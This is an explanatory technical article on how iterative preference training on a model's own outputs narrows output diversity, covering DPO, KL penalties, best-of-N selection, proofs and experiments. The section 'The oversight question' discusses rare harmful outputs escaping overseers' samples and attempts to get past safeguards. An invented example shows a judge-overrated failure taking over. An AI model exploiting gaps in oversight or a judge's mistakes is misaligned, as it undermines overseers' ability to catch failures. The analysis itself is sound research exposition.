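# Diversity collapse when models train repeatedly on preference data they generated themselves

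## How models train on preference data they generated themselves

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes text by randomly drawing tokens according to those probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. After first training the model on ordinary text, developers usually adjust it toward answers that people prefer. One common method uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training then makes that answer more probable relative to the other.

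A model can generate its own preference pairs. It writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and a good answer and a bad one become a pair. The model trains on these pairs, then writes the answers for the next round. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, credit iterative training of this kind with some of the best open models of that time. It spares developers the cost of collecting new human comparisons. But because each model supplies the next one's training data, an answer that the model stops writing also disappears from the data. Repeating the loop tends to narrow the range of what the model writes. Researchers call a large drop in the variety of outputs to the same prompt "diversity collapse".

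### One round of the loop

A model given the prompt "Suggest a present for a grandmother who gardens" might sample four answers: a rosebush, a day at a botanical garden, a pair of leather gloves and a book about soil. A judge then scores them 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0 out of 5. The judge may be a person, a reward model (a second network trained to predict human ratings), a program that checks answers, or the model itself, instructed to grade. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself as the judge.

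The next step is to choose a pair of answers to train on. The usual rule, called greedy selection, takes the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, in this case the rosebush and the book. The day at the botanical garden scored half a point below the winner but isn't used in training. Xiong and colleagues list best-and-worst sampling among the common ways of making the training data more varied, along with drawing answers from several saved versions of the model and tuning the sampling temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities). This is odd, because although the two chosen answers differ a lot, the rule discards every answer that scored between them.

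The same steps run over thousands of prompts, and the resulting pairs train the model. In the next round, the new version writes four new answers to each prompt. These samples are on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model. Rosebushes are now more common among them. Once three of the four answers are rosebushes, the judge is mostly ranking rosebushes against each other, and the gloves may not be among the answers it scores.

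### The DPO loss and what it aims at

The training step often uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised so that developers could train on pairs without first fitting a reward model to them. Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

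Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy usually made before training began. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the first probability divided by the second, so it measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 2 means the probability has doubled. The constant $\beta$ scales these changes, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs.

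Before the first update, both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the rosebush and halves that of the book. The difference between the logarithms is then 1.39. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, reduces this to 0.139, so the loss falls only to 0.626. With a small $\beta$, the model's probabilities have to change a lot before the loss levels off.

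The loss depends only on the difference between how much the preferred answer's probability changes and how much the rejected answer's does. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected answer's falls further, and the probability they lose goes to answers that no judge compared. If the judge always decides a given pair the same way, the loss on that pair has no minimum. It keeps approaching zero as the difference grows, so in practice the length of training is the main limit on the difference.

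DPO is a shortcut to an older objective, which reinforcement learning from human feedback also uses:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's answers, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under that model and its probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

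Calculus gives the best possible model exactly. *On-Policy Self-Distillation* and many earlier papers contain the derivation, which takes a few lines. Fix the prompt, require the probabilities to sum to 1, and set the derivative for each answer to zero. Then $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a constant, and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

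where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base model tilted exponentially by the reward. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ cancels, leaving the DPO loss.

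The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model gives each of the four presents a probability of 25%, and the reward is the judge's score divided by 5, so the rosebush gets 0.9 and the day out 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$, that gap of 0.1 makes the rosebush $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the day out at the optimum. The optimal probabilities are 66% for the rosebush, 24% for the day out, 9% for the gloves and 0.45% for the book.

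That is narrower than at the start, but far from collapse. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that, with no penalty, a model that puts all its probability on one answer is optimal even if several others have the same reward. With the penalty, every answer the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is weak, because a probability of one in a billion satisfies it.

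### When the reference model moves

After the first round, developers have to choose a reference model for each new round. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original one throughout. Many others use the model from the previous round, which *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes as the typical choice in iterative DPO.

With a fixed reference, Xiong and colleagues explain, training always searches within a set distance of the starting model. If the reference is replaced each round, the penalty limits only the size of each step. The steps add up, and the model can travel as far from its starting point as the rewards take it. In the ideal case the arithmetic is simple. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $T$ rounds they are proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(Tr/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.1$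 end where a single round at $\beta = 0.01$ would. For the four presents:

| Answer | Start | Fixed reference, any number of rounds | Replaced reference, 2 rounds | Replaced reference, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosebush | 25% | 66% | 87% | 99.3% |
| Day at a botanical garden | 25% | 24% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Gloves | 25% | 9% | 1.6% | 0.005% |
| Book about soil | 25% | 0.45% | 0.004% | under 0.00001% |

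Real runs differ from this account because training stops before it reaches the optimum, four samples represent a whole distribution poorly, and the judge's scores are noisy. The predicted direction is still right, and researchers have proved a similar limit for repeated greedy selection. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) treats this movement as a benefit and proves that each idealized round brings the model closer to the optimum implied by the judge's preferences, though whether this is beneficial depends on the judge. *TPMM-DPO* emphasizes the risk that a model absorbs errors from noisy preferences and carries them forward when it becomes the next reference.

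### Two neighbouring methods

In its original form, DPO uses a fixed set of human preferences, collected once by having people compare pairs of answers. Training on this data can also make a model's answers less varied, but the preferred and rejected answers in the data stay as varied as they were at the start. When a model repeatedly generates its own preference data, the data become less varied along with the model. Lanchantin and colleagues give this as the reason online training, which draws new answers at every step, is more prone to collapse. Their own DPO runs lost more variety online than offline.

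The other closely related method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. A program compares the model's final answer with the known solution and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Training uses no preference pairs. It raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer according to its reward, then samples again, so the data are never more than a few updates old. Preference training can also use an answer checker, as Xiong and colleagues do to label pairs. The two approaches sometimes perform similarly. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (2025) reports that several rounds of DPO matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with less compute.

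In theory, a reward of 1 or 0 should preserve variety among correct answers. Each correct answer gets the same multiplier, $\exp(1/\beta)$, so their proportions relative to one another stay the same. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction that this may fail in practice, because a real network cannot represent every distribution and may be unable to represent the ideal one. It can represent a distribution concentrated on a single correct answer, and when $\beta$ is small, that distribution scores better than a more varied one that is sometimes wrong. Some developers also omit the penalty, as in the reinforcement learning stage of the open Olmo 3 models, which Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examine in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

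### Measuring variety

The simplest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number. For example, these three answers about the grandmother all suggest the same gift: "Buy her a rosebush." "Roses to plant, perhaps?" "Consider giving some rose plants." They contain 13 words, all different, so their score for single words is 13/13, or 1.0. The answers "Buy her a rosebush," "Buy her a book," and "Buy her a ticket" contain 12 words, 6 of them different, so they score only 0.5, even though they suggest three different gifts.

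In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowd workers to write sets of replies. The wording varied within every set, but the workers were asked to vary the content in only some of them. Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but counting distinct n-grams did not separate them. Tevet and Berant also found that raising the sampling temperature changes the wording of a model's output much more than its meaning.

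Semantic diversity is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The score is the average distance between all pairs of answers, so it is near 0 if they all mean the same thing and higher if their meanings are more spread out. Karouzos and colleagues compute it over sixteen answers per prompt.

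An average distance is hard to read as a quantity, though. If a model chooses evenly between two wholly different ideas, two random answers differ half the time. With four ideas the figure is 75%, and with eight it is 88%, so the measure barely moves just where variety is greatest. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, goes from 2 to 4 to 8. It is an effective number of different answers. To compute it, put the similarity of every pair of $n$ answers into a table $K$, take the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, and calculate

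$$\text{Vendi score} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

A set of $n$ answers scores 1 if they are all identical and $n$ if they are all completely different. If three of four answers are the same rosebush and the fourth is a book, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

None of these numbers is definitive. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures and found that the most popular, average distance, was worse than several alternatives at detecting how many groups a dataset contains, how evenly the data is spread across them and how far apart they are. Random sentences would also score well on most of these measures, so *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) warns against interpreting diversity without considering quality.

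Researchers can calculate policy entropy without finished answers ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training). At each position in the text it is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in the vocabulary, and researchers average it over positions. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls entropy a direct proxy for the diversity of a model's reasoning paths, which slightly overstates the connection, because a choice between two synonyms raises entropy as much as a choice between two methods of proof.

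For problems with a right answer, one measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. Both score 50% with one sample, but with eight samples the first scores 99.6% and the second still scores 50%. A fall in pass@k at large $k$, while single-sample accuracy holds or rises, is therefore a sign that training has removed useful variety. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates pass@k for one problem by drawing $n$ answers, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and $k = 3$, the estimate is 53%. Plugging the 20% success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 49%, and this shortcut gives estimates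 that are too low on average.

### The oversight question

The arithmetic of pass@k also applies to unwanted behaviour. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the same estimator for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets past a model's safeguards. Overseers judge a model largely by the outputs they sample, so they seldom judge its rare outputs. After two rounds with a replaced reference, the book about soil appears about once in 25,000 answers. A reviewer who reads a few hundred will almost certainly conclude that the model never suggests it, though a model with millions of users would still suggest it every day. A rare failure, meaning a harmful behaviour in a very small share of outputs, can occur at the same frequency. Narrowing may make such failures rarer along with everything else, which improves safety if the judge scores them low. It may also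 leave them in place while the samples that overseers read grow more alike and more reassuring. The important measure is then coverage, the share of the behaviours a model can produce in use that its overseers have seen and judged.

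## A proof that repeated selection concentrates a model on the top-scored outputs

When each round's model becomes the next round's reference, the KL penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a simple loop of this kind, with image generators in mind. Midjourney makes four pictures for each prompt, and users enlarge the one they like best. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and developers can train new generators on it. The training data contain only the chosen pictures, without the rejected ones or any scores. Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeating the loop still maximizes the score behind the users' choices, and that in the limit the model produces only outputs with the highest score.

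### One round of choosing and refitting

Fix one prompt, and let $p_t(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ under the model after $t$ rounds. The model draws $K$ outputs independently and a judge picks one. The choice is noisy: output $x_k$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

where $r$ is the judge's score. With $K = 2$ this is the Bradley–Terry model that underlies DPO, and an output scored 1 beats an output scored 0.5 about 62% of the time. Developers then train the next model to imitate the winners. The proof assumes unlimited winners and a model that can represent any distribution, so the new model's distribution is exactly the distribution of the winners.

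Any of the $K$ draws may turn out to be $x$, each with probability $p_t(x)$, and $x$ must then win against the other $K-1$. Adding up the $K$ equal cases gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(x)}}{A_K}\right]$$

where $A_K$ is the average of $e^r$ over the $K$ candidates, $x$ included, and the expectation runs over the other $K-1$ draws. As $K$ grows, the law of large numbers turns $A_K$ into the average of $e^r$ over all the model's outputs, and the update becomes

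$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies the probability of an output $x$ by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales, so after $t$ rounds $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t r(x)}$. The optimum of the KL-regularized objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The two distributions are identical if the starting model is the reference and $\beta = 1/t$.

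Ten rounds of picking winners and imitating them therefore give the same result as a single optimization with $\beta = 0.1$. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, since imitating winners doesn't look like maximizing a reward under a penalty. A developer who chooses the number of rounds is also choosing $\beta$, even if it doesn't appear in the code.

### Why scores rise and their variance vanishes

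In the large-$K$ case, the average of $e^r$ after a round equals the old average of $e^{2r}$ divided by the old average of $e^r$. Rearranged, that is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

so the gain is proportional to the variance. For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]/e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest score the starting model can reach. Their proof expresses the gain through the squared differences between candidates in the same set. If all $K$ candidates score the same, the judge picks at random and the round changes nothing. The result concerns $e^r$ rather than $r$ itself, which changes the units but not the ranking of outputs.

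The average of $e^r$ can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so its gains over all rounds have a finite sum. Each gain is at least a fixed fraction of that round's variance, so the variances also have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. The average must therefore approach $e^{r_*}$. The probability of scoring close to $r_*$ never falls from one round to the next, so if the average stayed below $e^{r_*}$ by a fixed amount, the variance would stay above some positive number and couldn't shrink to zero.

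If the starting model has a positive probability of producing a top-scored output, repeated selection converges to the starting distribution restricted to the top-scored outputs and rescaled to sum to 1. Even an output that starts with a probability of one in a million approaches probability 1 if no other output the model can produce scores as high.

As in a single optimization, outputs with exactly equal scores keep their starting ratios, however many rounds the loop runs. In a test on artificial data with eight clusters, Ferbach and colleagues gave every point within a fixed distance of one cluster's center the same top score, so that the model would converge to that region and not to a single point. Exact ties are common with an answer checker that returns 1 or 0, but rare with a reward model that returns decimals. Even a score gap of 0.01 between two equally good answers multiplies their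 ratio by 2.7 over a hundred rounds.

### Four behaviours over twenty rounds

Here is an invented example, which comes from none of the papers. A model has four possible behaviours: a good answer A, a weaker answer B, a failure that the judge catches, and a failure that the judge overrates, as real judges sometimes do. The large-$K$ update gives these probabilities:

| Behaviour | Score | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
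|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.050 | 0.0035 | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Caught failure | −1 | 0.009 | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Overrated failure | 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Over the first six rounds, the good answer rises to its peak of 94% and the caught failure nearly disappears, so the loop appears to be working. Over the same rounds, the overrated failure grows from 0.1% to 3%, and it overtakes the good answer in round 13.

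The judge's average score gives little warning. It rises by 0.07 in the first round, by only 0.016 in the sixth, and by 0.06 in the thirteenth, so the curve flattens just before the failure takes over. The variance of $e^r$ falls from 0.31 to 0.12 by round 5, then climbs to 0.78 in round 13 before heading for zero. The theorem guarantees that the variance eventually vanishes, but the first dip is not a sign of convergence.

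Making the overrated failure rarer delays its takeover only slightly. It gains on A by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, every round, so a failure a thousand times rarer would take over only 14 rounds later. The size of the judge's mistake matters more. If the judge scored the failure 1.1 instead of 1.5, the failure would need 64 rounds to catch up with A.

Smaller candidate sets also slow the concentration. The multiplier in the exact update is always below $K$, so with $K = 2$ no output can double its probability in one round. Ferbach and colleagues describe a small $K$ as a form of regularization for this reason. In the example with $K = 2$, the overrated failure would have a probability of 1.2% after ten rounds, compared with 20% under the large-$K$ formula, and would overtake A in round 30. Over repeated rounds, the model converges to the same limit for every $K$ of at least 2. *Self-Consuming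 Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a minimum speed at which a worse output loses ground to a better one, and this minimum rises with $K$. In the paper's image experiments, results with $K = 10$ were almost indistinguishable from the large-$K$ limit.

### Strict best-of-N selection

A Bradley–Terry judge sometimes picks the worse output, but greedy selection never does, and it concentrates the model much faster. In best-of-N sampling, a model draws $N$ answers and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate answers selected this way. They point out that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N distribution is the same as best-of-$N^2$ sampling from the original. For example, picking the best of eight winners, each the best of its own eight answers, is the same as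 picking the best of 64.

Suppose one behaviour has the highest score, with no ties, and the model produces it with probability $p$. The winner is something else only if all $N$ draws miss it, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$. If the next model imitates the winners exactly, its chance of not producing the behaviour is $(1-p)^N$, and the following round raises that to the power $N$ again. After $t$ rounds the behaviour has probability

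$$1 - (1-p)^{N^t}$$

With $N = 8$ and $p = 0.001$, this gives about 0.008, 0.062, 0.40 and 0.98 over four rounds, so the overrated failure in the example would take over in round 4 instead of round 13. Answer B would drop from 39% to 0.06% in one round.

The formula contains no scores because best-of-N selection depends only on rank. It picks a failure scored 1.001 over A just as reliably as a failure scored 1.5, so a small scoring error that puts the wrong answer first does as much harm as a large one.

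Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N sampling is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective with penalty $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, if the reward is the logarithm of the share of the model's outputs that an answer equals or beats, plus a small correction for ties. After $t$ rounds, $\beta$ is therefore $1/(N^t - 1)$. This shrinks exponentially in the number of rounds, but it can't be compared directly with the $1/t$ of the Bradley–Terry loop because the rewards are on different scales. DPO on best-and-worst pairs may concentrate the model at a different speed, because it also pushes down the loser and stops before reaching an optimum.

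*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-N selection converges, and that mixing the starting model back in each round changes the limit. With suitable mixing rates, the loop solves a version of the problem that still has a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, so lower-ranked answers keep some probability.

### Mixing in reference data every round

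Developers can also mix the data instead of the models. In each round, a share $\eta$ of the training data consists of selected outputs, and the rest comes from a fixed reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, such as human-made data or samples from the starting model. Every output then keeps at least $1-\eta$ times its reference probability, so nothing in the reference data vanishes.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the loop starts at the reference distribution, the average of $e^r$ stays at or above its starting value. If $\eta$ is also below $1/K$, no output's probability can exceed its reference probability by more than a factor of $(1-\eta)/(1-\eta K)$, and the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays below the logarithm of that factor. With $K = 2$ and one third selected data, the factor is 2, so a failure that starts at 0.1% can never pass 0.2%, however highly the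 judge scores it. This guarantee is strong, but larger candidate sets require a larger share of reference data. With $K = 8$, more than seven eighths of the data must come from the reference.

This doesn't establish that the mixed loop converges. Under the same condition on $\eta$, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the loop converges to a single limit, and that small changes in the scores move this limit only slightly. Without reference data, a small change can produce a completely different limit. For example, two tied answers may share the probability equally, but raising one score by any amount eventually gives that answer all of the probability.

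For large $K$, Wei and colleagues give the limit as a formula:

$$p(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z - \eta\, e^{r(x)}}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^r$ in the limit. Applied to the four behaviours, with the starting model as the reference, it shows how much the mixing share matters. With half reference data, the overrated failure settles at 0.7%. With one fifth, it settles at 57%. The caught failure survives in both cases, at 0.5% and 0.2%, because the reference data restore it every round. Reference data protect whatever they contain, so a developer who wants to preserve variety without preserving failures has to remove the failures from the reference data first.

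### The image experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including planes, cats and trucks. They started with an image generator trained on 50,000 of these photographs. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a simulated judge selected 2,500 of them for retraining. The judge scored images with a separate classifier that is 92% accurate on the ten classes.

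In one experiment the score was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane. Over ten rounds the generator collapsed onto planes, as the theorem predicts. Another experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whichever class that was. The class shares still grew steadily more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. Precision, a measure of how realistic the individual images are, rose over the same rounds, so someone inspecting images one at a time would have seen no decline in quality.

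When Ferbach and colleagues ran the confidence experiment with real photographs making up two thirds of each round's data, the classes stayed roughly equal. The average score rose and then leveled off.

Wei and colleagues ran a similar loop for 20 rounds with a judge who favored planes. The share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When half the data was real, the share settled near 50%, and when 90% was real, all ten classes stayed close to equal. They also chose reference data to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks above 8% each. One third reference data was enough when it consisted almost entirely of those four classes, but one half was not enough when it was an even mix of all ten.

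### When the judge is not fixed

The theorem assumes a single judge whose scores never change. Zhao and colleagues model disagreement among raters as random noise added separately to each candidate's score. Averaging over the noise gives each output one effective score. Without reference data, the loop still converges to the outputs with the highest effective score.

Disagreement can preserve variety if it has a different structure. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, have one of two judges, picked at random, choose from each whole set of candidates. If the first judge makes a share $q$ of the choices, the large-$K$ update multiplies an output's probability by

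$$q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}$$

When the first judge's favorites become rare, that judge's average in the denominator falls, which raises the multiplier on the favorites that remain. Falahati and colleagues prove that both groups of favorites survive if each judge scores the other's favorites low enough and all other outputs lose share every round. The more strongly the judges disagree, the closer the two groups' shares come to $q$ and $1-q$. Outputs that neither judge ranks near the top still disappear. Mistakes can survive in the same way. If one judge makes a tenth of the choices and overrates a failure, that failure could settle near 10% of outputs.

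Judges' preferences may also change in response to the model's outputs. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, users' preferences drift toward the average output, and any distinct output can become permanent if it gets far enough ahead both in the model and in users' preferences. With enough reference data, the process reaches the same limit from any starting point. The proof of this is very conservative. At the settings of their main experiments, it requires that fewer than one example in ten billion be a selected one, although 10% worked in practice. Preferences in those runs also moved by only 1% of the gap per round, so the experiments mostly test a nearly fixed judge.

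*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers hostile judges, whom a company pays to make bad selections on a rival's platform. The average of $e^r$ for genuine users still rises if their $e^r$ correlates positively with the attackers' exponentiated scores across the model's outputs. If the correlation is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise, and Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defense.

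### When the fit is not exact

Real training doesn't reproduce the winners' distribution exactly. When Wei and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news articles about four topics, the theory predicted the direction of change better than the exact proportions. With a judge who favored sports, over 90% of the text was about sports by round 10. But when they trained the same model only on an even mix of the four topics, its output was uneven and the topics' shares fluctuated between rounds.

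Finite samples matter most for rare behaviours. A caught failure with probability $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ appears about once in 40 billion outputs, so no realistic training set would contain it. The overrated failure can also disappear this way, but only early on. If the first round keeps 500 winners, there is a 37% chance that none of them is the overrated failure, and a model that fitted those winners exactly would lose it before the judge could reward it.

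## Retraining on a model's own outputs without scoring them

In Ferbach and colleagues' proof, retraining leaves the model unchanged when all outputs score the same. In practice, models often get worse when developers retrain them on their own unscored text, an effect known as model collapse. The damage must come from finite samples and imperfect training, which the proof leaves out, or from ways of generating text that favor some outputs over others. Preference loops have these problems too, so some of their loss of diversity may not come from the judge.

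### Zero change on average

Gradient training on a model's own samples also changes nothing on average, as *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) points out. For each sampled answer $y$, training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$. Averaged over the model's own samples, these moves cancel:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

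In the paper's experiments, models that trained for a single pass on exact samples kept the same entropy for five rounds. Further passes break the cancellation, because after the first pass the samples no longer come from the current model and training starts to fit chance patterns in them. Ordinary self-training made the models steadily more confident, including about their mistakes, but had much less effect on what they knew. Rescaling the models' output scores afterwards could undo most of the change.

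Even when updates average to zero, individual updates can do harm. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two answers, and a random update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. The average is still 50/50, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 either way. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that entropy falls in expectation when every sample gets the same reward. This holds even if the reward is −1, which makes training lower the probability of whatever the model writes. Training with this reward usually raises entropy, but the theorem predicts that rare, large drops outweigh the gains, and the paper's experiments show such drops.

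### Why rare behaviours disappear first

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace model collapse to three kinds of error. Sampling error arises because a finite sample misrepresents the model that produced it. Fitting error comes from the training procedure, such as the biases of gradient descent. Model-class error arises when the new model can't represent the data however long it trains, just as a single bell curve can't match data with two peaks. Sampling error, the main one, destroys variety even in a model that fits its data perfectly.

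Suppose a developer draws 500 samples and the next model reproduces their frequencies exactly. A behaviour with probability 0.001 is absent from all 500 with probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. The next model then never produces it, so it can't come back. Repeating the step gives these chances that a behaviour has gone for good:

| Starting probability | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
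|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 61% | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 4% | 21% | 42% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

However, a behaviour's average frequency over many runs never changes, so its average frequency must rise in the runs where it survives to offset the runs where it disappears. The rarest behaviour in the table lasts ten rounds in 8% of runs, and in those runs it grows to about 1.2% of outputs on average, twelve times its starting share.

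Geneticists call this process drift. Shumailov and colleagues show that it always ends with a single output remaining, and that each output's chance of being that output equals its starting probability. A failure that starts at 0.1% therefore has a one in a thousand chance of taking over. With a judge that overrates it, the failure is almost certain to take over once it has survived the first few rounds. Drift also changes common behaviours much more slowly than training with a judge does. With 500 samples a round, the probability that two random outputs differ shrinks by one part in 500 each round, so it takes about 346 rounds to halve. In the four-behaviour example, training with the judge cut the weaker good answer from 39% to 5% in five rounds.

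Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use this slowness to argue that total collapse is no threat to models trained on the whole web. The expected time until only one output remains grows with the number of samples, and with a quadrillion tokens of text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. Preference datasets are far smaller, so the argument applies to them only partly. But preference loops run for few rounds, and over ten rounds the main effect of drift is the loss of a model's rare behaviours.

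Real networks, though, generalize from similar examples and from earlier training, so a behaviour missing from 500 samples may keep a small probability in the next model. The 61% chance that the behaviour is missing from the data is therefore an upper limit on how often one round of sampling erases it.

### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens after every block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation was trained on that dataset and generated another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

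Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on artificial text, with five passes over each dataset, they reported that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. The second setting used ten passes instead of five, so the two results aren't perfectly comparable, but *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports the same pattern with another 125-million-parameter model. Without real data, the model's diversity fell almost to zero, and 10% real data per round was enough to prevent this.

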